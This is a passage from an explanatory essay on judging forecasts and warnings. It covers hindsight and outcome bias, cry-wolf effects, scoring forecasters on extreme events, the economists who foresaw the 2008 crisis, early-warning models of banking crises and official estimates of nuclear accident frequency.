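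Some of the shift could be reasonable learning from the outcome. A student who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that the mountains helped them more than the account suggested. Fischhoff accepted this possibility and ran two more experiments in which such learning would not justify a shift. In one, students who had read an ending had to answer as they would have if they had not read it. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who had not read one. The average shifts were 9.2 and 8.7 points, not significantly smaller than before.

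### Misremembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and a colleague also tested people's memory of real forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

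These errors made their forecasts look more accurate than they were. Too many of the events they had originally called extremely unlikely or impossible went on to happen, but hardly any of the events they *remembered* calling unlikely had happened. Commentators who sum up their own record from memory may therefore leave out many of their misses without intending to deceive.

People may also forget how seriously they took a false alarm. A Japanese comic gave rise to a prophecy that a great disaster would strike Japan on 5 July 2025, but no such disaster occurred. For *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, Sakakibara and Ozono (2026) surveyed the same 318 adults two days before the date and five days after it. Belief in the prophecy averaged 2.18 on a seven-point scale beforehand, but people's later recollections of their belief averaged 1.89. They also remembered less anxiety and stockpiling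 than they had reported. Those who had believed more strongly widened the period in which they would count a disaster as fulfilling the prophecy.

Only five people in the sample scored above the midpoint of the scale, so hardly anyone had believed it firmly. The study also had no comparison group for whom the disaster happened, so ordinary forgetting or embarrassment could explain part of the change.

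In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, people guessed a set of quantities and later learned some of the true values. They then remembered their guesses as closer to the truth than they were, but they also made better guesses about new items. People who now understand a subject better seem to find it hard to recall how they saw it before.

### How large the effect is

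*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect size, *d*, of 0.39. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which makes studies that used different scales comparable. At an effect size of 0.39, if answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome will rate it as more probable than the average person who doesn't.

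Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in an earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, found an effect of nearly the same size. They called it small, reporting an overall correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. Even a small bias matters here because it pushes most judges in the same direction, so averaging their opinions won't remove it.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work. The success is a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.60 with 890 participants. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also repeated a related 1977 experiment and found a *d* of 0.40 with 608 participants.

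Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant effect. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12. The other failed replication in the atlas, a 2024 work by Pinto on the same question, reports its result in a nearly identical sentence, so the two may describe the same data. One clear success and one or two failures leave real doubt about how well short accounts of obscure events produce the bias. They are weaker evidence against the bias in general, because researchers have also found it in many other tasks.

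### Judging decisions by their results

Hindsight bias changes how probable an event seems to have been, while outcome bias can distort people's judgment of a decision even when they know the probability. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

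The students had the physician's information, including the 8%, so the death was no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards agreed that outcomes should not count, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, as people do in real life, whereas Baron and Hershey's students had rated both. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the *d* was 0.77. These effects are much larger than the averages for hindsight bias, but they come from a single scenario.

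The replication differs from the original on one point. Most participants said that the outcome should affect their judgment, and only 44 said that it should not. Some may have taken "the outcome" to include the possible outcomes the physician had to weigh. If they did not, many people judge by results on principle, and pointing this out won't change their minds.

Baron and Hershey also tested decisions to play safe. In one case, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An official who evacuates a town before a storm that then misses it is in a similar position. The decision may have been right given the forecast, but residents can now see what they would have saved by staying at home.

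### Was the disaster foreseeable?

Courts must answer this question when they decide whether someone was negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on a city that had just built a drawbridge. An operator on duty all winter could raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to block the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

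The researchers divided 76 Stanford students among three versions of a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony. In one version, a city committee was deciding whether to hire the operator. The witnesses disagreed about the risk. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, but a retired inspector recalled four or five cases in 40 years. The other two versions presented almost the same evidence, but in them the city had decided against an operator, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the bakery was suing.

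Only 24% of the students on the committee voted to hire the operator, but 57% of the students who acted as jurors held the city liable for not hiring the operator.

Some of the gap may arise because trials, unlike planning meetings, are about blame. The jurors also received no instructions on the burden of proof. The experiment cannot show which group judged the flood risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the committee was too relaxed. Anyone who defends officials for ignoring a warning has to consider this possibility as well as hindsight bias.

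Legal training does not seem to prevent hindsight bias. In a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges, some of whom knew the outcome. Those judges thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. However, knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether harm *in general* had been foreseeable. The researchers suspect that this question was too vague, because judges who knew the outcome would think of that particular harm and the others had to guess which harm it meant.

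An outcome can nevertheless be fair evidence about the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider this systematically. People who were unsure whether the annual risk was 5% or 0.1% should strongly favour 5% after a disaster. But to blame an official, they also need to know whether the evidence available beforehand pointed to the higher figure. A forecaster who said 5% deserves a better score after the disaster, even if nobody else had good reason to listen at the time.

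### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

A warning can be worth acting on even if most such warnings are wrong. Suppose the drawbridge city could take its precaution for $100,000 each time it received a warning, and one warning in five was right. Acting on 100 warnings would cost $10 million and prevent 20 floods that would have done $20 million in damage. The city would save a net $10 million despite 80 false alarms. But after a few false alarms it might stop responding, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

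LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested for the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. Participants saw a series of overnight temperature forecasts and decided each time whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them when to salt, and the researchers varied how often this advice was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and that the researchers considered the cry-wolf effect moderate.

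Field evidence on tornado warnings is mixed. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths.

Ten years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. The true share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People's own estimates of that share were unrelated to the true figure, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

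Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, because people may not do what they say. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that raise the death toll, and statistical adjustments can miss some of those differences. It is also hard to see how a county's false alarms could discourage people from sheltering if they don't know how many there have been. Perhaps people react to a recent run of false alarms they experienced themselves rather than to the long-term average.

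That would fit events in Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the evacuation alarm there sounded repeatedly without cause. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents who never came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. By contrast, in a 2012 survey cited by Sakakibara and Ozono, many people in Ghana who had learned that a message predicting an earthquake was a hoax said they would still believe future predictions. This evidence doesn't settle how false alarms affect trust in warnings of pandemics or financial crises. Those warnings are less frequent than tornado warnings and may take years to prove false.

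Stating a probability seems to limit the damage from false alarms. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people who saw the probability of freezing along with the advice followed the advice more often and made better decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study using a similar game, found that probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take a precaution. False alarms did more harm to the flat recommendations because these had implied certainty. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of both. People warned of a 20% chance already know that the event probably won't happen, so they have less reason to feel misled when it doesn't.

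### Reducing hindsight and outcome bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier studies that explained the bias to people, urged them to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, and none of these methods worked. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reaches the same conclusion about warning people of the bias, though he thinks it might help to have them reconstruct how things looked at the time.

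One way to counter hindsight bias is to ask how events could have turned out differently. In one of Kamin and Rachlinski's two trials, the judge told jurors to think of all the ways in which the flood might not have happened. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of jurors who didn't hear the instruction. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of 25 percentage points. But Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, considers it promising to instruct jurors beforehand.

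Participants had more to do in the earlier successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, where they had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred or list facts that supported those outcomes. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain why this might work better than a general appeal to think carefully. When people look for the causes of an outcome, they mostly notice facts that fit it, and this produces hindsight bias. More thought of the same kind can make the bias worse, but having to explain a different outcome makes people look for the facts they overlooked. Someone reviewing a missed warning of a bank failure could therefore write down, before giving a verdict, the best reasons anyone had at the time for thinking the bank was sound.

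Forecasters can avoid misremembering their own probabilities by writing them down. The researchers who studied Nixon's trips could detect the false memories only because they had kept the original answers. Forecasters also need to write down the event and the deadline, or they can later change what counts as a hit, as the believers in the Japanese prophecy did with its date. Even a complete record won't stop readers from thinking that a disaster was obvious, or from judging a decision by its result.

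Raters who don't know the outcome avoid both of those errors. Fischhoff's students who read no ending judged past events in this way. Courts have trouble keeping the outcome from jurors, who can infer from a lawsuit over a flood that there was a flood. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest withholding the outcome from expert witnesses instead. In a malpractice case, for example, the expert would see only what the doctor knew when treating the patient.

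The same method could work for old warnings. A rater would receive the warning, its date and the evidence available at the time, and judge how well the evidence supported the warning. The evidence should come from original documents, not later histories. A dissertation also called *I knew it all along* found that biased authors write biased accounts of past events, and that reading one can increase the reader's hindsight bias. Raters should also see a mix of warnings that came true and warnings that didn't, or they will guess that a disaster followed every one. The best-known cases are the hardest to disguise, because an economist reading a 2006 warning about American mortgages will know what happened next.

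## Financial crises and the economists who foresaw them

After the banking crash of 2008, newspapers celebrated a handful of economists who had predicted it. A *New York Times* headline that year read "Dr. Doom", the nickname of Nouriel Roubini of New York University, and a 2009 *Guardian* headline read "He told us so". *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects such headlines and notes that people credited these economists with superior predictive ability.

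Roubini and others publicly predicted a good deal of the crash, though officials tended to say that nobody had foreseen it. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer 2009) quotes Glenn Stevens, then governor of Australia's central bank, as saying in December 2008 that he knew of no one who had predicted the course of events. But a correct call on one crash isn't enough to distinguish a good forecaster from someone who always predicts crashes.

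### Judging forecasters on disasters alone

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round produces a number, which could represent a quarter's inflation or a bank's losses. The numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each number is the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can know beforehand and a random part, which accounts for two thirds of the variance.

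The perfect forecaster announces the knowable part. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and announces 0 every time. The extremist has the same information as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5. These are their average squared errors:

| | All rounds | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| **Unconditional** | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| **Extremist** | 6.96 | 1.61 |

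Over all rounds, the extremist's error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's. A judge who looked only at the highest 5% of outcomes would still pick the extremist, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, of which only a third, or 0.7, was knowable on average. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these rounds, while the extremist, who adds 2.5, is only about 1.1 too high, which explains the reversal. An extremist who added 1.4 would do better still, with a squared error of about 0.3.

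Lerch and colleagues find that the reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then gets the extremes right too. In this set-up, adding 2.5 to the forecast improves the score on the top 5% of outcomes only if chance accounts for more than about 60% of the variance. Adding 1 helps once chance accounts for about a quarter, so mild exaggeration can look like skill even when events are fairly predictable.

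Judges can still examine extreme cases separately if they select them by forecast rather than by outcome. When the perfect forecaster announced 2, the outcomes averaged 2, but when the extremist announced 2, they averaged −0.5, which reveals the exaggeration. The forecasts were made before the random part of each outcome was determined, so the effects of chance average out within each group. Selecting the highest outcomes instead favors rounds in which chance raised the number, and no forecaster could have foreseen that.

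Scoring economists' warnings means listing every time one of them said a crash was likely and counting the crashes that followed. Journalists usually start with the crash and look for people who predicted it.

Selecting by outcome can also give forecasters a reason to over-warn, if they expect scrutiny only after disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015. A criminal trial would have been much less likely if they had warned of an earthquake and none had followed.

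### Giving extremes more weight

It is reasonable to care more about a forecaster's performance on crashes than on ordinary quarters, but multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for extreme outcomes turns a proper score into an improper one. If only outcomes above 1.64 count, forecasters do best by claiming that the number is certain to exceed 1.64. Similarly, an economist scored only in crash years would do best by predicting a crash every year with 100% confidence.

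A sound method puts the weight on certain questions and scores them in every round. One such score, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, works as if the judge had asked a long series of yes-or-no questions about whether the number will exceed 1.7, 1.8, and so on upwards. The judge adds up the Brier scores for all the questions. In a quiet round the answer to every question is no, so a forecaster who gave high probabilities to large numbers scores worse.

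The censored likelihood score adapts the logarithmic score in a similar way. After an extreme outcome, it uses the probability density the forecaster gave to that exact value. After any other outcome, it uses only the total probability the forecaster gave to non-extreme outcomes, so errors about which non-extreme outcome would occur don't affect the score.

Lerch and colleagues tested these scores by having the same three forecasters give full probability distributions. When only the highest 5% of outcomes were counted, the extremist again did better than the perfect forecaster on the ordinary logarithmic score, with 1.88 against 2.30 (lower is better). The censored score, averaged over all rounds, was 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. The threshold-weighted score gave the same order, but the perfect and unconditional forecasters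 were almost tied, at 0.018 and 0.019.

Weighting does not solve the shortage of disasters, however. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that gave the wrong probabilities to extreme outcomes. When they put most of the weight far out in the tail, tests based on weighted scores identified the correct forecast much less often than a test based on the plain logarithmic score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that both forecasts gave to all the data, and the logarithmic score comes close to doing this.

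### Why a correct extreme call can be a bad sign

The extremist in the simulation exaggerates deliberately, but forecasters can produce the same pattern by taking weak evidence too seriously. Denrell and Fang use a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) to argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can indicate poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, and so correctly predict more of the ones that occur.

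An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Outcomes again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster receives a hint, which is the true outcome plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The careful forecaster announces half the hint, which is the most accurate forecast on average. The overreactor announces the hint unchanged. An extreme outcome is one in the top 5%, and an extreme call is a forecast at or above the cutoff for an extreme outcome.

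| | Careful | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| **Average squared error** | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Extreme outcomes called in advance** | 12% | 65% |
| **Extreme calls that came true** | 62% | 27% |

The overreactor predicts five times as many extreme events and is the worse forecaster overall. If the two types of forecaster are equally common, overreactors make about 84% of the correct predictions of extreme events.

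In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. The example supports the weaker claim that a success counts slightly in the forecaster's favour, but less than making the extreme call counted against them. The chance that the call came from an overreactor is about 92% before anyone knows whether it is right, and falls to 84% when it comes true.

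Denrell and Fang report that data from two laboratory experiments fit their model. According to the introduction to Denrell's interview, the participants remembered for successful wild bets were on average the worst predictors. Denrell thinks personality explains the wild predictions in the laboratory, but that professional forecasters also have incentives to make them, such as television ratings.

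### The *Wall Street Journal* forecasters

Denrell and Fang also studied professionals, using forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes a *Boston Globe* account of the study. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. The economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

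The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to foresee a period of high inflation. Sohn said he based his forecast on a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which led him to conclude that people must have money to spend. In the two previous survey periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

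These results cover only three years of ordinary economic indicators and no financial crisis. The threshold for "extreme" is also low. If the average forecast for inflation was 2%, an outcome of 2.4% counted. An economist who is poor at predicting quarterly inflation might still be good at recognising a fragile banking system.

A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations criticises the short period and the measure itself. It gives the correlation between extreme hits and average error as 0.53, and argues that some such link would arise by chance, because anyone who makes many unusual forecasts will have both more unusual hits and larger errors. This is true, but it is also much of Denrell and Fang's point that judging economists by their extreme hits favours those who make the most extreme forecasts. Someone could still make extreme calls rarely and usually be right, like the careful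 forecaster in the example, but only a count of the failed calls would reveal it.

Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* advises investors and the media to follow the conservative forecasters, who had the best records. That is good advice for someone who wants a forecast of next quarter's interest rate but poor advice for someone worried about a crash, because forecasters who stay near the consensus will rarely warn of one. FT Alphaville points out that the consensus tends to miss even ordinary recessions.

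### Bezemer's twelve

Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, tried to separate people with real insight into the 2008 crisis from lucky guessers. He searched for published predictions and applied four criteria. Analysts had to explain how they reached their conclusion. They had to predict a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explain the link between them. They had to have made the prediction themselves, in public. The prediction also had to include some timing.

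Twelve people met these criteria, including Roubini, Robert Shiller of Yale, the British economist Wynne Godley, the stockbroker Peter Schiff and a Danish graduate student. The timing criterion excluded Raghuram Rajan, later governor of India's central bank, who argued in 2005 that bad incentives in financial markets endangered the economy. It also excluded Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

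Bezemer recognized that with so many commentators making predictions, some would have been correct by chance, and people would later have repeated those predictions and forgotten the rest. He answered that lucky guessers should have no theory in common, but the twelve, as he reads them, did. They paid close attention to debt, distinguished financial wealth from real assets, and thought of the economy in terms of the balance sheets of households, firms and governments.

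A shared theory makes it unlikely that the twelve were guessing independently, but permanent pessimists can share a theory too. People who believe that rising debt ends in a crash will predict one whenever debt rises, and they will all be right when one comes. Testing the theory would require counting the crashes its followers predicted that never happened, in all countries and decades, and Bezemer does not attempt this.

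His appendix contains some of the material for it. Godley argued from 2000 that a housing slowdown would bring an American recession. Kurt Richebächer, an investment newsletter writer, predicted in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". Dean Baker, of a Washington research institute, described the dangers of the bubble in 2002. The recession began in December 2007. An economist who predicted every January from 2002 to 2007 that a recession would begin within a year would have had one hit and five false alarms.

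A longer deadline makes such predictions more likely to come true. Bezemer accepted a 2006 forecast by the investor Eric Janszen that the United States would enter a recession "within years". Ten American recessions began between 1948 and 2001, about one every six years. At that rate, a recession has about a 50% chance of starting within any four-year period. Predicting a recession "within years" is therefore unimpressive, but predicting that falling house prices would cause it is more informative.

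Others on the list made riskier predictions. In 2005 the British writer Fred Harrison used an 18-year cycle in land prices to predict that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008, and British house prices started to fall in November 2007. In November 2006 Baker predicted that the American economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007. It grew by about 2%, and the recession started only at the end of the year. Baker was too early, but the forecast was precise enough for us to measure the error.

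At least one of the twelve was counted as a success too early. Stephen Keen, an Australian economist, wrote in 2006 that Australia would be in recession long before it reversed the growth in its debt, and that it might be in one already. Bezemer, writing in June 2009, supported this with official forecasts that the Australian economy would shrink that year. It grew instead, and Australia became known for avoiding recession. Keen's warning about Australia was a false alarm, although he was right that a serious financial crisis was approaching elsewhere.

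### After the famous call

Roubini's warnings were more detailed than most. In summer 2005 he predicted that American house prices, adjusted for inflation, would probably fall by at least 30% over three years. In August 2006 he wrote that the slump in housing was enough to cause a recession, and that the troubles of subprime lenders might be an early sign of wider distress. That November he described how the damage would spread from construction to car making and other manufacturing, and then to shops. He also gave a speech at the International Monetary Fund in 2006 explaining how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system. FT Alphaville says this explanation would have been valuable even if he had been wrong about the severity of the recession.

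His reputation after 2008 made his later forecasts newsworthy. In October 2010 he put the chance of a second American recession at 40%, following what FT Alphaville calls the "40 Per Cent Rule". A forecaster who gives a dramatic event a 40% chance can claim credit if it happens and say they never thought it likely if it doesn't. The next American recession didn't begin until 2020.

This tactic works only if nobody keeps a list of forecasts. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 40% earns a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.04 for a less dramatic forecast of 20%. One such result is weak evidence of poor calibration. But if someone gave 40% to ten unrelated events and none of them happened, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 0.6% of the time.

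Meredith Whitney, an analyst, became famous for her warnings about banks. She then predicted widespread defaults on the debts of American towns, cities and states. In 2011 the *New York Times* ran the headline "A seer on banks raises a furor on bonds". The widespread defaults did not happen. Her success with banks was a weak reason to trust her on municipal bonds, which depend on tax revenue and state law.

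The journalist Henry Blodget defended Whitney before the outcome was known. He argued that, whether or not she was right, people now knew about the shortfalls in public budgets and dozens of analysts were checking the figures. Any alarm that attracts attention can be useful in this way, so being useful doesn't show forecasting skill.

### Statistical warning signals

The economist Paul Samuelson joked in a 1966 column, quoted in Scientific American, that "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions". At least four of those nine predictions, or 44%, must have been false alarms. Bezemer's list doesn't include a count of false alarms. They are easy to count for a share index because anyone can look up when it fell. Economists have built early-warning models that can be checked in the same way.

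The simplest method is the signals approach, which Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made popular in 1999. A researcher chooses an indicator, such as the ratio of private debt to national income, and a threshold. Crossing the threshold counts as a warning that a crisis will follow within a fixed period, often two years. Each month in each country is then a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct silence.

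Researchers often summarise the result as a noise-to-signal ratio:

*Noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate ÷ hit rate*

The false alarm rate is again the share of quiet periods with a warning. Random warnings give a ratio of about 1, and lower is better. The invented chemical inspectorate described earlier has a false alarm rate of 3.4% and a hit rate of 60%, so its ratio is 3.4/60, or about 0.06.

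Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio of false alarm rate to share of crises caught can produce a model that almost never warns. Suppose a very high threshold catches 5% of crises and gives false alarms in 0.2% of quiet periods, for a ratio of 0.04. A lower threshold catches 70% of crises and gives false alarms in 10% of quiet periods, for a ratio of 0.14, so this method would choose the higher threshold even though it misses far more crises.

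O'Brien and Wosser, in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, therefore also use a measure of "usefulness", which takes into account how much policymakers mind missed crises compared with false alarms. If θ is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1, the loss from a model is

*θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate*

Usefulness is how much lower this loss is than the loss from ignoring the model and either always or never warning, whichever loses less. With equal weights, usefulness is 0.02 at the high threshold and 0.30 at the low one. A policymaker can disagree with the choice of θ, but it is stated openly.

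Early tests of the signals approach on currency crises gave mixed results. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* describes a 1999 test in which the approach did better than random guessing and only slightly worse than a more elaborate statistical model. A 2003 test confirmed that the approach could identify vulnerable countries, but it gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would start.

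A model can also fit past crises closely without being able to predict new ones. It is fairer to test a model out of sample, by fitting it to data up to some year, forecasting the following years, and then moving the cut-off forward. In such tests, machine-learning models that had matched past banking crises very well did worse than logit models, a much simpler standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. With so few crises in the data, a flexible model can easily fit coincidences rather than causes. The logit models would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis for many countries using only earlier data.

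### Booms in credit and asset prices

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest estimates of how well booms predict crises, using data from 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Rapid growth in debt was a weak predictor on its own. When the ratio of private debt to national income grew one standard deviation more than usual over three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three years was only about 5 percentage points higher.

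Debt and asset prices rising together gave a much stronger signal. Greenwood and colleagues place a country in the business "red zone" if its three-year growth in business debt is in the top fifth of all cases and its growth in share prices is in the top third. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices. To qualify, household debt had to rise by more than about 7.6% of national income in three years while real house prices rose by more than roughly 13%.

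| Chance that a crisis begins | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Business red zone** | 13% | 45% |
| **Household red zone** | 14% | 37% |

When neither debt nor asset prices were growing fast, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. Of the crises in the sample, 64% came within three years after at least one kind of red zone.

Henry Paulson, Timothy Geithner and Ben Bernanke, three leading American officials in 2008, have described financial crises as largely unpredictable. The results only partly contradict them. A 45% risk of a crisis within three years is far above normal and may justify tighter limits on bank lending, but most warnings are still not followed by a crisis in that time. In addition, 36% of crises came without a red-zone warning.

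The effect on a forecaster's overall score is also modest. In the business data, a crisis followed within three years in about 12% of all cases. A forecaster who always said 12% would have an average Brier score of about 0.106. One who said 45% in the red zone and 10% outside it would score about 0.099, only 7% better. The improvement is small because just 6% of cases were in the zone, and in the rest the two forecasts were 12% and 10%. The average score greatly understates how much the difference between 12% and 45% matters to a government in the zone.

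The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Under the model's three-year deadline, its warnings in 2002 and 2003 were false alarms and those from 2004 to 2006 were hits. Godley and Baker were also warning in 2002 and 2003, and critics who count those warnings as failures should count the model's early warnings as failures too.

Greenwood and colleagues chose their indicators after 2008, so hindsight could have helped them. They checked for this and found similar results when they set each year's thresholds using only earlier data, and when they ended the analysis before the 2008 crisis. The strongest reply to the hindsight concern is that Borio and his colleague Philip Lowe had reported in 2002 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises in 34 countries. Bezemer left Borio off his list because a 2004 paper of Borio's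 gave no timing, but Borio had already helped publish a rule that anyone could test on later crises.

Stricter thresholds would make each warning more reliable but miss more crises. Greenwood and colleagues calculate how a government should weigh one error against the other. They conclude that never acting on these warnings makes sense only if false alarms do far more harm than missed crises, perhaps implausibly more. This conclusion assumes that early action reduces the risk or the damage, which is harder to establish than the chance of a crisis.

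### Many countries, but fewer separate tests

Crises began in about 4% of the years Greenwood and colleagues studied, or one every 25 years for an average country, so scoring forecasts for a single country would take a long time. By pooling countries, they had 1,281 country-years and about 51 crises. They could also count every year that correctly had no warning, because debt and asset prices are recorded in years without a crisis too.

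It is also easier to decide whether a predicted crisis happened, although lists of crises differ. Greenwood and colleagues use a list based partly on bank share prices. It includes an episode if bank shares fell by more than 30% with evidence of widespread bank failures, or if there was a banking panic. Other lists rely on historians' accounts, and one of them includes crises in the United Kingdom in 1984 and 1995 that the share-price list omits. Depending on the list, the frequency of crises ranges from 2.6% to 4.0% a year. A forecaster's record could therefore change with the choice of list, but Greenwood and colleagues found similar results with all three lists.

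The 1,281 country-years are not independent tests, because booms spread across borders. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but 33% of the countries in the sample were in the business zone and 36% in the household zone. When Greenwood and colleagues included conditions in other countries, their estimate of Germany's risk of a crisis within three years rose to 37%, and Germany had a crisis in 2008. Including other countries improves the forecasts, but the link between countries also means that many of the hits in 2007 and 2008 came from one international boom.

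Warnings also cluster in consecutive years within a country. Sweden was in the business red zone in 1987, 1988 and 1989, and had a crisis in 1991. With a three-year deadline, that single boom produced one false alarm and two hits. Greenwood and colleagues widen their margins of error to allow for both kinds of overlap. The 45% risk over three years is still clearly higher than the 8% in countries with middling growth in debt and share prices. The difference over one year, 13% against 4.5%, is not statistically significant.

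## Nuclear accidents and the official estimates of their frequency

Regulators and reactor builders publish expected frequencies for the accidents they most want to avoid, so we can score their reassurances the same way we score an economist's warnings. The usual figure is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. The core contains the uranium fuel, which keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down and can melt if nothing cools it.

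*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) collects the published estimates of accident frequency for three reactor designs that India had bought or planned to buy. They are about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR, 5 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident in India at "1-in-infinity", which is zero. India had run its reactors for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, but the chance of such a run would be 67% even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

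### How engineers build up an estimate

Engineers calculate figures like these by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because they can't get them by counting accidents. PRA starts from parts that fail often enough to count. Analysts choose an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an event tree that branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a simple tree for a broken pipe, in which the reactor should shut down automatically, either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water, and another system then has to remove the remaining heat.

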